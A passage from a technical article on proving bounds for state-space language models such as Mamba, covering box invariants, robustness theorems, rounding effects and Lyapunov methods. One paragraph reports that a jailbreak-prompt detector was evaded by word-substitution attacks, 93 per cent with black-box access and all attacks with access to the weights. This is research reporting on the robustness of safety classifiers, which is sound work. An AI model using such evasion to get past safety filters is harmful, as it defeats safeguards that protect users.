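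|h_t| ≤ a_t |h_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t) |c_t| ≤ a_t M + (1 − a_t) M = M

The state starts at zero, so by induction it stays between −M and M at every step. This interval is an inductive invariant for the cell, and the intervals for all the cells form a box that always contains the layer's state.

Humphries and Midgley credit the result to a slightly earlier paper, Horbatko's *Sessa* (2026), where it is a lemma in an analysis of how quickly different architectures forget.

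The toy loop x = 0.5·x + u, with u between −1 and 1, is a special case. It can be written as 0.5·x + 0.5·(2u), so its equilibrium is 2u, which lies between −2 and 2, and the lemma gives the same interval as before. Mamba's transition changes from token to token, but the proof still holds because each step is a weighted average whatever the weights are.

### Where M comes from

The proof assumes a limit on c_t, but the layer computes B_t and u_t from its input, which depends on the text. For the older networks, Jacoby and colleagues had to bound one layer before they could bound the next. In the models that Humphries and Midgley study, each Mamba block begins with a layer normalisation, so it can be bounded without first bounding the block before it.

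A layer normalisation takes the d numbers that enter the block at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the i-th number by a trained constant γ_i and adds another, β_i. (The program also adds a tiny constant ε to the variance, so that it never divides by zero.) Before the multiplication by γ_i, the numbers z_1, …, z_d add up to zero, and their squares add up to less than d. If z_1 is large, the others have to cancel it, and for that their squares must add up to at least z_1²/(d − 1). The two facts together give

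z_1² + z_1²/(d − 1) < d, and so |z_1| < √(d − 1)

The same holds for every coordinate. With d = 64, no normalised number can exceed 7.94 in absolute value, even if the numbers entering the block are in the millions.

Humphries and Midgley carry this limit through the rest of the block with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and computes the interval of possible results. The normalised numbers pass through a matrix, the short convolution and a smooth activation function to give u_t. Further matrices turn u_t into B_t, C_t and a number z_t that determines the step size Δ_t. The intervals at each stage form a box that depends only on the trained weights. M is the largest possible value of |B_t u_t|, divided by λ.

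This M holds for every input sequence, including token sequences that no user or model would produce, so the bound is open-loop. Because each block has its own normalisation, one can compute M for any block without knowing anything about the blocks before it.

Plain interval arithmetic is wasteful in the first of these stages. It allows all 64 normalised numbers to be 7.94 at once, although their squares add up to less than 64. Humphries and Midgley therefore bound the normalisation and the matrix after it together. Let v be one row of the matrix after multiplication by the constants γ_i. Apart from a fixed shift due to the β_i, the largest possible output is

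√d · ‖v − v̄‖

where v̄ is the mean of the entries of v, subtracted from each of them, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. For example, take 64 weights of which half are 1 and half are −1. Bounding the two stages separately gives about 508, and the combined formula gives 64. The smaller figure can't be improved, since some inputs come as close to it as one likes.

Humphries and Midgley checked much of this in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checked parts are the exact update formula, the box invariant, the limit on a normalised coordinate and the first part of the combined bound. They tested the Python code that computes M for a trained model, but did not verify it.

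### A constant box instead of a growing one

The invariant in Jacoby and colleagues' main example, m ≤ 3(t − 1), grows looser at every step because the network keeps its whole memory and adds the new input to it. A Mamba cell instead lowers the weight on its old state by as much as it raises the weight on the new input. The bound is therefore constant, and the proof needs neither a time variable nor a maximum length.

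A general-purpose verifier could easily miss this. Suppose that a_t can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9 and that h_{t−1} and c_t both lie between −1 and 1. The new state then also lies between −1 and 1. But interval arithmetic bounds a_t h_{t−1} and (1 − a_t) c_t separately, in effect using a_t = 0.9 in the first and a_t = 0.5 in the second, so it allows the new state to reach 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. It can confirm that the state stays in a box only if the box extends at least from −5 to 5. On one of Humphries and Midgley's trained models, interval arithmetic gave boxes about 95 times as wide as the invariant. If Δ_t can come arbitrarily close to zero, a_t can come arbitrarily close to 1, and interval arithmetic gives no finite box at all.

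The older tools would thus have struggled with Mamba's recurrence even at a small size, unless a line of algebra had first simplified it. Once a_t appears as a single variable, the inductive check is trivial for each cell. Mamba-2.8B has 5,242,880 cells, but most of the work would be computing the boxes for B_t and u_t from the weights, which should take little more compute than running the model on a few tokens. Humphries and Midgley did not compute these boxes for any released language model, so it is unclear how large M would be in practice.

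### An invariant for two runs

Many useful claims compare two runs of a model, one on the original input and one on a slightly altered input. The box alone shows that the two states are never more than 2M apart. This limit stays the same however small the alteration is, so it can't be used to show robustness.

Humphries and Midgley's main theorem gives a limit that shrinks with the alteration. A tilde marks the altered run. Suppose that at every step

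- the timescales Δ_t and Δ̃_t differ by at most a factor e^ρ,
- the equilibria c_t and c̃_t differ by at most η,
- c̃_t lies between −M and M.

If both runs start from the same state inside the box, then at every step

|h_t − h̃_t| ≤ η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

If M = 1, the equilibria are identical, and the timescales differ by up to 1 per cent, then the states are never more than 0.02 apart, even after a million tokens.

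The proof starts from the difference e_t = h_t − h̃_t. Subtracting one update from the other and rearranging gives

e_t = a_t e_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)(c_t − c̃_t) + (a_t − ã_t)(h̃_{t−1} − c̃_t)

The first two terms form another weighted average. The last term arises because the two runs have different transitions, and it could make the gap large by adding a little at every step.

It cannot do so, because the weight on the new input, 1 − a_t = 1 − exp(−λΔ_t), rises from zero and flattens out as Δ_t increases. Multiplying Δ_t by some factor above 1 therefore multiplies this weight by at most the same factor. It follows that

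|a_t − ã_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a_t)

Since h̃_{t−1} and c̃_t both lie between −M and M, they are at most 2M apart, and so

|e_t| ≤ a_t |e_{t−1}| + (1 − a_t) [η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)]

This has the same form as the update of a single cell, with the term in square brackets in place of the equilibrium, so the argument for the box also applies to pairs of states.

The proof depends on measuring the change in the timescale Δ_t as a ratio. If we knew only that λΔ_t changes by at most 0.01, then when λΔ_t is 0.0001 the transition could change by 99.5 times the weight on the new input, and such errors accumulate. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* gives an earlier bound that measures the change as a difference and grows linearly with the length of the sequence. The ratio is also easy to control in Mamba, because Δ_t = log(1 + exp(z_t)) and so log Δ_t changes by no more than z_t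 does.

How much room for improvement is left? Humphries and Midgley answer this by constructing two runs that drift far apart. The altered run's equilibrium alternates between M and −M, and the original run's is the same plus η. On the steps where the altered equilibrium is M, the original run has the longer timescale by the factor e^ρ, and on the other steps it has the shorter one. One run therefore gives more weight to the high values and the other to the low values. As the timescales become small, the gap approaches

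η + 2M (e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1)

When η is zero, the theorem's limit is (e^ρ + 1) times this value, or about twice this value when the change in the timescale is small. Humphries and Midgley searched numerically for larger gaps at lengths from 10 to 1,000, starting from 64 random sequences and from sequences shaped like the construction, and found none. They did not prove that none exist, and did not check the theorem or the construction in Isabelle.

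The theorem improves on the plain limit of 2M + η only if e^ρ is less than 2. A small error in a sensor reading can meet this condition in every cell. Replacing one word with another may well double or halve the timescale in some cells, and for those cells the theorem gives no tighter bound than the box already does.

### How tight the bound is on trained models

The theorem is nearly tight for a single cell, but a user would want to know how far the output of a whole block can move. Humphries and Midgley tested this on small models of financial data. They used about 4.55 million records from one day's order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell) for SPY, an American exchange-traded fund. Each model reads 100 successive records, with 43 measurements in each, and predicts the change in price over the next 100 records. It has two Mamba blocks, each with 128 channels and 16 state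 numbers per channel, or 2,048 cells per block.

They trained two versions, both with the exact update rule. One keeps the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, the range from which Gu and Dao draw Mamba's initial timescales. The other uses Mamba's own formula, which allows timescales arbitrarily close to zero. On held-out data, the first version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual returns, so it had learned something.

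For each block, Humphries and Midgley computed a certificate, a limit on how far the block's output can move per unit of change in its normalised input. The certificates hold for every input and every length, and range from about 6 million to 19 million. They therefore don't rule out that a change of one millionth in the normalised input could move the output by about 6 units or more.

Humphries and Midgley tested how far the blocks' output moves by using gradients to search for small changes with the largest possible effect. They ran these attacks on four held-out stretches of data at each of the lengths 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. No attack exceeded a certificate, but for changes of one millionth, the certificates were between 306,000 and 3.23 million times as large as the largest effects found. The attacks are heuristic searches and can miss the worst case, but they would have to miss it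 by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more for these certificates to be close to tight.

The theorem's certificates do roughly match how the effect of an attack changes with length. Between length 10 and length 5,000, the largest effect found by attack grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.3, partly because longer sequences offer more positions to search. At the last position alone, it grew by a factor of 1.06 to 2.3. Humphries and Midgley also computed certificates that measured the change in the timescale as a difference. Without a lower limit on the timescale, these grew by a factor of at least 445 over the same range. On the first version, they were tighter than the theorem's certificates for about the first 8 steps, but about 540 times as large by step 5,000. On the second version, they were looser at every length and about 20,000 times as large by step 5,000.

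Humphries and Midgley also traced where in a block the certified limit loses precision. After each stage, they compared the limit with the largest change produced by randomly perturbing the block's input. The table gives the ratio of the two at each stage for the first block of the first version. The last column divides each ratio by the one above it.

| Stage | Certified limit ÷ largest change found | Increase at this stage |
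|---|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence, u | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| B | 134 | 16 |
| Equilibrium, c | 537 | 4 |
| State, h | 15,400 | 29 |
| Readout, y | 324,000 | 21 |
| Output of the block | 46,500,000 | 144 |

Random perturbations are weaker than attacks, so these ratios overstate the loss, but they still show which stages lose the most. The recurrence contributes a factor of 29 here, and 18 to 39 across all the blocks. The gate and the output matrix, which come after the recurrence and contain no loop, contribute the most in every block, a factor of 98 to 147. At each stage, the certificate covers the case where every quantity takes its worst possible value at the same moment. By the end of the block, this means 128 channels all at their extremes and all pushing the output in the same direction.

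A separate calculation supports this explanation. For each held-out stretch of data, Humphries and Midgley followed a small change through the block using the actual values. In the recurrence, for instance, they replaced 2M with the actual distance between the state and the equilibrium. For changes of up to 0.0001, the bound was at most 12.7 times the effect that the attacks found. Measuring the timescale as a ratio hardly mattered here, because the actual timescale is known at every step. Leaving it out changed the bound by at most 0.034 per cent.

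So most of the precision is lost because a single bound has to cover every possible input, and 5,000 steps of recurrence add little loss by themselves. This is encouraging for verification, because methods that track how quantities vary together, such as the star sets used for older networks, might recover part of the loss in the stages without a loop. But the bound of 12.7 is a weaker kind of result than the certificate. It holds only near one known sequence, so every other sequence needs a new computation. For generated text, the sequence is known only after the model has written it.

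### From one block to the whole model

The box invariant extends to a model with any number of blocks, because each block normalises its own input. The two-run theorem does not extend as easily, because a difference between the runs that leaves the first block passes through the second block's normalisation, which can magnify it. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the numbers entering it, which is close to zero when those numbers are almost equal. The normalisation magnified small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 on the inputs that occurred in the data, but by about 653 on an input whose entries are all equal. A certificate that covers every input has to allow for at least the larger factor.

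Humphries and Midgley did not compute a certificate for the two blocks together. Multiplying the two certificates of the first version gives about 6 × 10^13, even without the factor for the normalisation. Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks, and a product of 64 such certificates would be too large to be useful.

### What the released code computes

The proofs so far concern the exact update rule. As Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out, the original paper states this rule, but the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 computes

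h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t

The transition is the same, but the input term is simpler. Lahoti and colleagues show that this term comes from approximating an integral by its value at one end of the step.

The new state is still a weighted average, because one can write the input term as (1 − a_t) times a larger equilibrium. With x = λΔ_t, the old equilibrium grows by the factor

x / (1 − e^(−x))

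which lies between 1 and 1 + x. For x = 0.1 it is 1.05, and for x = 10 it is almost exactly 10. The factor has no upper limit, so a bound on the state now requires an upper limit on the timescale. The layer normalisation supplies one, since it confines z_t to a box and Δ_t depends only on z_t. Humphries and Midgley extend the two-run theorem in the same way, for runs that start from zero. Let G be the largest value of the factor and let η now bound the change in the original equilibrium. The limit becomes Gη + 3GM(e^ρ − 1).

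The two-run theorem does not cover Mamba-3, the newest version, because its transition can rotate the state as well as shrink it, and when it rotates the state it is not a number between 0 and 1. Lahoti and colleagues gave Mamba-3 a state made of complex numbers so that it can solve tasks that require tracking a changing situation.

### Rounding

All these results assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result to a limited number of digits. Suppose that rounding changes the state by at most r at each step. The inductive argument then gives

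|h_t| ≤ M + r / (1 − a_max)

where a_max is the largest possible transition. In the first version of the order-book model, 1/(1 − a_max) is about 1,100. With float32, the usual 32-bit format, Humphries and Midgley estimate that the total error in one run is at most about 0.0002·M.

An error of this size hardly affects the box, but it matters for bounds on very small differences between two runs. For changes of one millionth, the two runs' combined rounding error exceeded the certified change in 49 per cent of the cells in one block and 61 per cent in the other. In the version with Mamba's own formula, the smallest timescale that the boxes allow is about 10^(−21), which makes r/(1 − a_max) too large to be useful. Rounding thus brings back the dependence on the smallest timescale, which the theorem had removed.

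A transition can also round to exactly 1, and then the argument fails. The format bfloat16, which stores a number in 16 bits and is common in AI, has no value between about 0.996 and 1. It therefore rounds to 1 a transition of 0.9991, which the slowest cells of the first version can reach. The cell then keeps all of its old state and still adds new input, like the toy loop with a factor of 1. About 1,100 steps of the most extreme input would take such a cell's state from zero to M, and further steps would take it past M. This assumes that the program stores the state precisely enough to register such small additions. In the second version, the slowest transitions that the boxes allow also round to 1 in float32.

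Operators have a reason to store the state with fewer digits, because reading it from memory at every token takes time. If a program computes the update exactly and rounds only when it stores the result, the state stays inside the box, provided that M is a number in the format, because rounding cannot then carry a smaller number past M. The stored values can still drift away from the correct ones inside the box, and this affects the text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a paper on a hybrid model by the chip company NVIDIA, reports that the model's outputs became up to 37 per cent longer when its developers stored the Mamba state in 16 bits instead of 32. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) likewise reports that hybrid reasoning models produce longer reasoning when their state is in bfloat16.

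The drift comes from the rounding rule. According to *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026), rounding to the nearest available number discards small updates, and the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. NVIDIA's developers solved the problem with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, so the errors tend to cancel.

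*ReplaySSM* (2026) compares the two rounding rules on several models. After 32,000 tokens with a 16-bit state, rounding to the nearest number disturbed one hybrid model's output 15 times as much as stochastic rounding did. In some tests with even fewer bits, the state overflowed or was no longer a valid number. In exact arithmetic, the box invariant rules this out for a Mamba layer.

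## When a linear recurrence stays bounded and when it does not

The proof that Mamba's state stays in a box relies on two features of its update. No state number in a layer feeds directly into another, and each step gives the new input exactly the weight that it takes from the old state. Many fixed-state models lack one or both of these features. Their updates are still linear in the state once the coefficients are known, so a verifier has to determine when a linear recurrence with bounded inputs stays bounded. This question is fully solved for constant coefficients. If the coefficients depend on the text, no algorithm can answer it in every case, so a proof has to use the specific form of the update.

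### Interval widths under constant coefficients

Take the recurrence h_t = A h_{t−1} + B u_t, with the same A and B at every step, and let every entry of every input deviate by up to δ from a given value. Suppose a box contains the old state, and let w_{t−1} be the list of its half-widths. The i-th new state number is a sum of terms A_ij h_j plus the input, and each term can deviate by |A_ij| times the half-width of h_j. Adding up the deviations gives

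w_t = |A| w_{t−1} + d

where |A| is the matrix A without its minus signs, and d_i is δ times the sum of the absolute values in row i of B. The text moves the centre of the box but does not affect its widths, so one calculation serves all texts of the same length.

The simplest way to keep the widths bounded is to limit the row sums of |A|. If every row sum is at most some q below 1, each step multiplies the largest half-width by at most q before the input widens it again, so the largest half-width never exceeds the largest d_i divided by 1 − q. When the largest row sum, called the row-sum norm of A, is below 1, the recurrence is a contraction, meaning that each step reduces the largest coordinate difference between any two states by at least a fixed factor.

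*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies this to a small classifier that labels online comments as toxic or harmless. Its state has 8 numbers, and it reads up to 64 words, each represented by 32 numbers. A comment counts as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and the interval for the final score lies entirely on the correct side of zero. The label then stays the same even if each of the 32 numbers for every word changes by up to δ.

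One version of the classifier was trained with a penalty that pushed the row-sum norm below 1, and its final norm was 0.999. The version trained without the penalty had a final norm of 1.091. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments, from a test set of 600, that could be certified for each version.

| Permitted change δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
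| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty helps, and it did not reduce accuracy, but the certified changes are tiny. A change of 0.0001 is smaller than the average difference between a word and the same word with a letter missing, and δ reaches the closest pairs of synonyms only at about 0.001. The classifier's scores are also close to zero. The average score for a correctly classified toxic comment was 0.14, while the interval's half-width at δ = 0.001 was mostly between 0.11 and 0.18. Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help more than a stronger penalty.

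In the same paper, Thapliyal trains a larger S4-type detector for prompts that try to make a model produce harmful text. It caught all the attacks in a fixed test set, but 93 per cent of the direct requests got past it when an attacker could replace words one at a time, and all of them did when the attacker could also see the weights. The formal result doesn't cover this detector. An ordinary linear classifier on the average word vector detected harmful prompts at least as well. Thapliyal still prefers the recurrent detector, mistakenly arguing that a linear one can't be certified. If every entry of every word vector changes by at most δ, so does every entry of the average, and the linear score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights.

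### Testing the claimed threshold

Thapliyal proves that the widths stay bounded when the row-sum norm is below 1. For a norm of 1 or more, the proof shows only that an upper bound on the widths diverges, which doesn't mean the widths themselves do. The proof therefore doesn't establish Thapliyal's claim that a norm of 1 is the exact threshold between classifiers that can be certified and those that can't.

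A matrix with two rows is enough to show this:

A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]]

The first row adds up to 1.5, so the row-sum test fails, but that test only considers boxes with equal sides. With d = (1, 1), the half-width of the second coordinate satisfies w_2 = 0.5·w_2 + 1 in the limit, so it settles at 2. The half-width of the first then satisfies w_1 = 0.5·w_1 + 2 + 1 and settles at 6. The box with half-widths 6 and 2 is an inductive invariant.

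The spectral radius of |A| determines whether the widths converge. It is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and in the long run powers of the matrix grow or shrink by this factor per step. For this matrix it is 0.5.

Boxes can also diverge when the state does not. Consider

A = [[0.6, 0.6], [−0.6, 0.6]]

This matrix rotates each point by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.6·√2, or about 0.85. Computing the box uses the matrix without its minus sign, which has a spectral radius of 1.2, so the box's half-widths grow by 20 per cent per step. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the box has a half-width of about 584,000 after 64 steps, although neither coordinate of the state ever exceeds 7.86. The box grows because the rotated set no longer lines up with the axes, and each step draws a new upright box around it that includes corners the state can't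 reach.

This example shows that interval propagation is not exact for constant coefficients, although Thapliyal describes it as exact. The largest deviation can be calculated exactly with little computation. An input k steps back contributes A^k B times that input, so the largest deviation of a state number is δ times the sum of the absolute values in its row of B, AB, A²B and so on. Terms of opposite sign can cancel inside A^k before the absolute values are taken, whereas interval propagation in effect uses |A|^k. The exact sum converges for every B if the spectral radius of A itself is below 1.

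The spectral radius of A is never larger than that of |A|, which is never larger than the row-sum norm. A penalty on the row-sum norm is therefore safe but stricter than necessary. Thapliyal's results also suggest that it is too strict. In one test, the share certified without the penalty at δ = 0.0001 fell to 42.1 per cent at 64 steps and stayed there up to 128. If the widths had grown by a factor of 1.091 per step, they would have increased more than 260-fold over those 64 steps. The spectral radius of |A| may have been below 1, or the texts may have been cut off at 64 words. In another experiment in the paper, the same share is zero by step 32, which contradicts both this result and the table.

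### When the text chooses the matrix

In a selective model, looking at each possible transition separately is no longer enough. Take

F = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and G = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

F moves the second coordinate into the first and doubles it, and G does the reverse. Each has a spectral radius of zero, and applying either one twice in a row gives zero from any state. But alternating them makes the state grow. Starting from (1, 0), G gives (0, 2), F then gives (4, 0), and after 20 steps the first coordinate is 1,048,576. If one word triggered F and another triggered G, a user could make the state grow without bound by alternating the two words.

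The quantity that replaces the spectral radius is the joint spectral radius of the set of possible transitions. For each length k, take the product of k matrices from the set, in whatever order makes its norm largest, and then take the k-th root:

limit, as k grows, of max ‖A_1 A_2 … A_k‖^(1/k)

The joint spectral radius of F and G is 2. If it is below 1, every product shrinks exponentially and bounded inputs give a bounded state. If it is above 1, some order of matrices makes the state grow without bound. At exactly 1, the products may stay bounded or may grow slowly.

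The joint spectral radius is hard to compute. Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices with rational entries, whether all products of the two stay bounded. Boundedness can still be proved when the joint spectral radius of a finite set is below 1, because all products of some length k then have a norm below 1, and a program that tries each length in turn will eventually find k. However, the program has to check m^k products for a set of m matrices, and a selective layer has infinitely many possible transitions.

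Real diagonal transitions with entries between 0 and 1 avoid the problem. The product of two diagonal matrices is diagonal, and each entry is the product of the corresponding entries, so no order of tokens can enlarge a number by passing it back and forth between coordinates. The old state can only shrink, but persistent inputs can still make the total large. If the transition is 0.999999 and every step adds 1, the state approaches a million, and no single bound holds for all transitions below 1. Mamba has such a bound because the weight on its input approaches zero as the transition approaches 1.

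### Ellipsoids as invariants

Where coordinates do mix, control engineers usually look for an ellipsoid in place of a box. They choose a symmetric matrix P for which V(h) = hᵀPh is positive for every state other than zero, and require a number q below 1 such that

V(Ah) ≤ q² V(h) for every state h and every possible transition A.

V is then a common quadratic Lyapunov function. The square root of V measures the size of the state, and every transition multiplies it by at most q. If each input adds at most b to this size, the ellipsoid of all states of size up to b/(1 − q) is an inductive invariant. For the matrix that turns by 45 degrees, P can be the identity, and the ellipsoid is a disc.

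A verifier can often cover infinitely many transitions by testing only the extreme ones. *MaRK* (2026), which concerns state-space models that adapt to their context, treats transitions that depend linearly on n parameters with fixed limits. The verifier then needs to test only the 2^n corners of the parameter box, because any weighted average of matrices that pass the test also passes. For diagonal transitions with entries between 0 and 1, the paper uses the identity as P, so no search is needed, though a fixed q also requires the entries to stay a fixed distance below 1.

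*Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) runs such a search on the trained weights of a recurrent component attached to a transformer. The largest spectral radius of any corner matrix was 0.732, but the common ellipsoid guaranteed only that the state's length, measured by the ellipsoid, shrinks to at most 0.952 of its previous value at each step. The state's ordinary length can first grow by a factor of up to 2.51. Unlike the figure of 0.732, the guarantee covers transitions that change with the input, but it doesn't extend to the closed loop.

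Ellipsoids are convenient because P can be found by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently. They do not always exist. The matrices

[[0.9, 0], [0.9, 0]] and [[0, 0.9], [0, −0.9]]

both have a row-sum norm of 0.9, so a square box works for any order. Suppose that an ellipsoid worked too. The first matrix sends (1, 0) to 0.9 times (1, 1), and the second sends (0, 1) to 0.9 times (1, −1), so 0.81·V(1, 1) would have to be less than V(1, 0), and 0.81·V(1, −1) less than V(0, 1). For every quadratic V, however, V(1, 1) + V(1, −1) equals twice V(1, 0) + V(0, 1). Adding the two inequalities would give 1.62 < 1, which is false. The turning matrix has an invariant disc but no invariant box, and this pair has the opposite.

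More flexible shapes take more computation to find. Ahmadi, de Klerk and Hall (2017) explain in *Polynomial Norms* that proving a system with switching matrices is stable amounts to finding an upper bound on the joint spectral radius. They study measures of size built from polynomials of higher degree than V. These can approximate any norm as closely as one likes, so a switching system with a joint spectral radius below 1 always has a polynomial that proves it stable. But even checking whether a polynomial of degree 4 defines a norm is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. Ahmadi and colleagues get around this with a series of semidefinite programs, each larger and more powerful than the last.

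### What control theory proves about Mamba

Three groups have applied these ideas to Mamba, with different assumptions. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* begins with the danger of switching and then shows that Mamba's own recurrence avoids it. Because every transition is exp(Δ_t A) with the same matrix A, multiplying two of them gives

exp(Δ_2 A) · exp(Δ_1 A) = exp((Δ_1 + Δ_2) A)

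so a sequence of tokens has the same effect on the old state as letting one unchanging system run for the total time. The token only decides how long the system runs before the next reading. This argument doesn't need A to be diagonal. It needs all the coordinates that mix with each other to share a timescale, and it needs exp(σA) to decay exponentially as the time σ increases. If its norm is at most K·e^(−ασ) and the continuous input B_t u_t has length at most b, then under the exact update rule the state never exceeds K·b/α.

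Humphries and Midgley compare this result with their own and note that it covers one layer without normalisation and assumes inputs from a known bounded set. For a single Mamba cell, K is 1 and α is the cell's decay rate, so the limit is the same as in their box. The paper also gives conditions for a common Lyapunov function in more general models, and algorithms that compute the constants from trained weights.

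*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that the maximal Lyapunov exponent of Mamba and Mamba-2 is never positive. This exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which each step stretches the distance between nearby states. If it is positive, nearby states separate exponentially, so small errors grow. The result is expected because the transitions are diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, and no product of such transitions can increase that distance.

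An exponent of zero rules out exponential growth but still allows linear growth. The toy loop with a factor of 1 has an exponent of zero, and a constant error in its input adds up without limit. Halloran and colleagues write that nearby runs converge when the exponent is zero or negative, but in this loop two runs that start apart and receive the same inputs stay equally far apart. As Humphries and Midgley point out, Halloran and colleagues also keep Δ_t, B_t and C_t at the original run's values in their calculation, whereas a changed word changes all three.

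Halloran and colleagues' experiments on rounding are at least consistent with the theorem. They measured how much a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changes when the computation uses 16 bits instead of 32. Averaged over several model sizes, Mamba's score changed by 0.10 percentage points in one 16-bit format and 0.48 in another. The score of Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, changed by 0.13 and 0.41 points.

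Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, cover the widest class of models and make the strongest assumption. They work in continuous time and treat the signal that determines the coefficients as separate from the input that drives the state, though in a language model the two are the same. They assume that a single Lyapunov function, which may vary slowly over time, decreases at a fixed minimum rate for every possible choice of coefficients, and that the norm of B is bounded. Under these assumptions, the influence of the starting state fades exponentially and the state stays within a bound that depends on the largest input, however the coefficients switch.

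The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a function, and Mamba may not have the required minimum decay rate. If time is counted in tokens, a cell's decay rate is proportional to Δ_t, which can be arbitrarily close to zero in Mamba's formula. The result based on irregular sampling avoids this problem by measuring time as the sum of the Δ_t.

Zubić and Scaramuzza also turned a related condition, passivity, into a training penalty. Passivity means that the energy stored in the state never increases by more than the input supplies. At each token, the program forms a matrix from the current coefficients, and the condition holds if that matrix has no positive eigenvalue. They tested the penalty on a forecasting model with a Mamba component, using seven datasets and four forecasting distances. The average violation fell by about 92 per cent, from 0.0358 to 0.0029, and the forecasting error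 changed by less than 0.02 per cent in every case.

The largest eigenvalue found fell only from 2.60 to 1.90, and a proof would need it to be zero or negative for every possible token. The penalty did not make the forecasts more accurate on disturbed data either. Zubić and Scaramuzza say that their condition is not a certificate for the whole network. A violation doesn't mean Mamba's state can grow without bound, since a system can be bounded without being passive.

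Some work that uses Mamba for control does not use these results. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026), which uses Mamba to predict how a machine will respond to commands, leaves a full stability analysis to later work. One reason it gives is that the recurrence varies over time.

### States that rotate

Each complex number in Mamba-3's state corresponds to a point in a plane. A transition multiplies the point's distance from the origin by some r_t between 0 and 1 and turns it by an angle that depends on the input. Turning doesn't change the distance, so

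|h_t| ≤ r_t |h_{t−1}| + |input term|

If the magnitude of the input term never exceeds (1 − r_t)M, the disc of radius M is an inductive invariant, by the same averaging argument as for real cells. The exact update rule meets this condition when M is the largest value of |B_t u_t| divided by the decay rate λ, because rotation during the step can only make parts of the input cancel and so cannot increase the term's magnitude.

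Programs often approximate the input term. Suppose it is at most Δ_t times a constant b, which also allows for a weighted average of neighbouring inputs, and that the decay rate is at least λ and the timescale at most Δ_max. The disc then needs the radius

b Δ_max / (1 − e^(−λΔ_max))

So a verifier can still bound a single run when the state rotates, provided that it uses discs. If it used separate intervals for the real and imaginary parts, the bounds could diverge, because a cell that turns by 45 degrees with r_t = 0.85 has almost exactly the matrix whose boxes diverged earlier.

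Comparing two runs is harder. Suppose a cell forgets very slowly and the two runs turn by angles that differ by a thousandth of a radian per step. After about 3,142 steps, what remains of an early input points in opposite directions in the two runs. A bound that shrinks with the alteration at every length therefore requires the difference in angle to become small whenever 1 − r_t does. This would hold if the model computed each angle as a bounded frequency times Δ_t, because a small Δ_t would then give a small angle. Extending the two-run theorem to Mamba-3 looks feasible under that condition, and Humphries and Midgley list it among their next steps.

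### The delta rule

Some newer fixed-state models, such as DeltaNet, use a matrix S as their state and treat it as a table of associations. Each token supplies a key k, a value v and a number β that sets how strongly to write. The update, known as the delta rule, is

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. To read the table at a key, the model multiplies S by it. If k has length 1, the entry stored under k becomes (1 − β) times the old entry plus β times the new value. With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. Entries under keys at right angles to k stay as they were.

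Whether the transition can stretch the state depends on the length of the key k. If k has length 2 and β = 1, the transition multiplies the part of the state along k by −3, so repeating the same token makes the state grow exponentially. If keys have length 1 and β is between 0 and 1, the transition stretches nothing. But it leaves everything at right angles to k unchanged, so it is not a contraction, and the joint spectral radius of all such transitions is exactly 1. Transitions with different keys mix the coordinates in different ways, so neither the argument for diagonal matrices nor the one based on a total running time applies.

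A decay gate solves the problem. Gated versions multiply the old state by a number g_t before the update. If g_t never exceeds some q below 1 and the written term βvkᵀ never has a norm above b, then the norm of the state satisfies

‖S_t‖ ≤ q ‖S_{t−1}‖ + b, and so ‖S_t‖ ≤ b/(1 − q)

*The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) applies the same argument to a simpler model with a separate gate on each state number, and obtains a box of the corresponding size. For q = 0.999 and b = 1, the limit is 1,000. Capping the gate this way also makes the model forget everything at some minimum rate.

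The delta rule allows a tighter bound, and the derivation also settles what happens without a gate. Each row s of the matrix S evolves separately, with one entry v of the value vector as its target. With β = 1, the update moves s to the nearest point at which s · k = v. In geometric terms, it projects s onto a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space). The update removes the part of s along k, which has length |s · k|, and puts a part of length |v| in its place. Since the rest of s is at right angles to k, Pythagoras' theorem gives

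‖s_t‖² = ‖s_{t−1}‖² − (s_{t−1} · k)² + v² ≤ ‖s_{t−1}‖² + v²

If |v| never exceeds V, a row that starts at zero has length at most V√t after t tokens, or 1,000·V after a million. A similar calculation gives the same limit for every β between 0 and 1.

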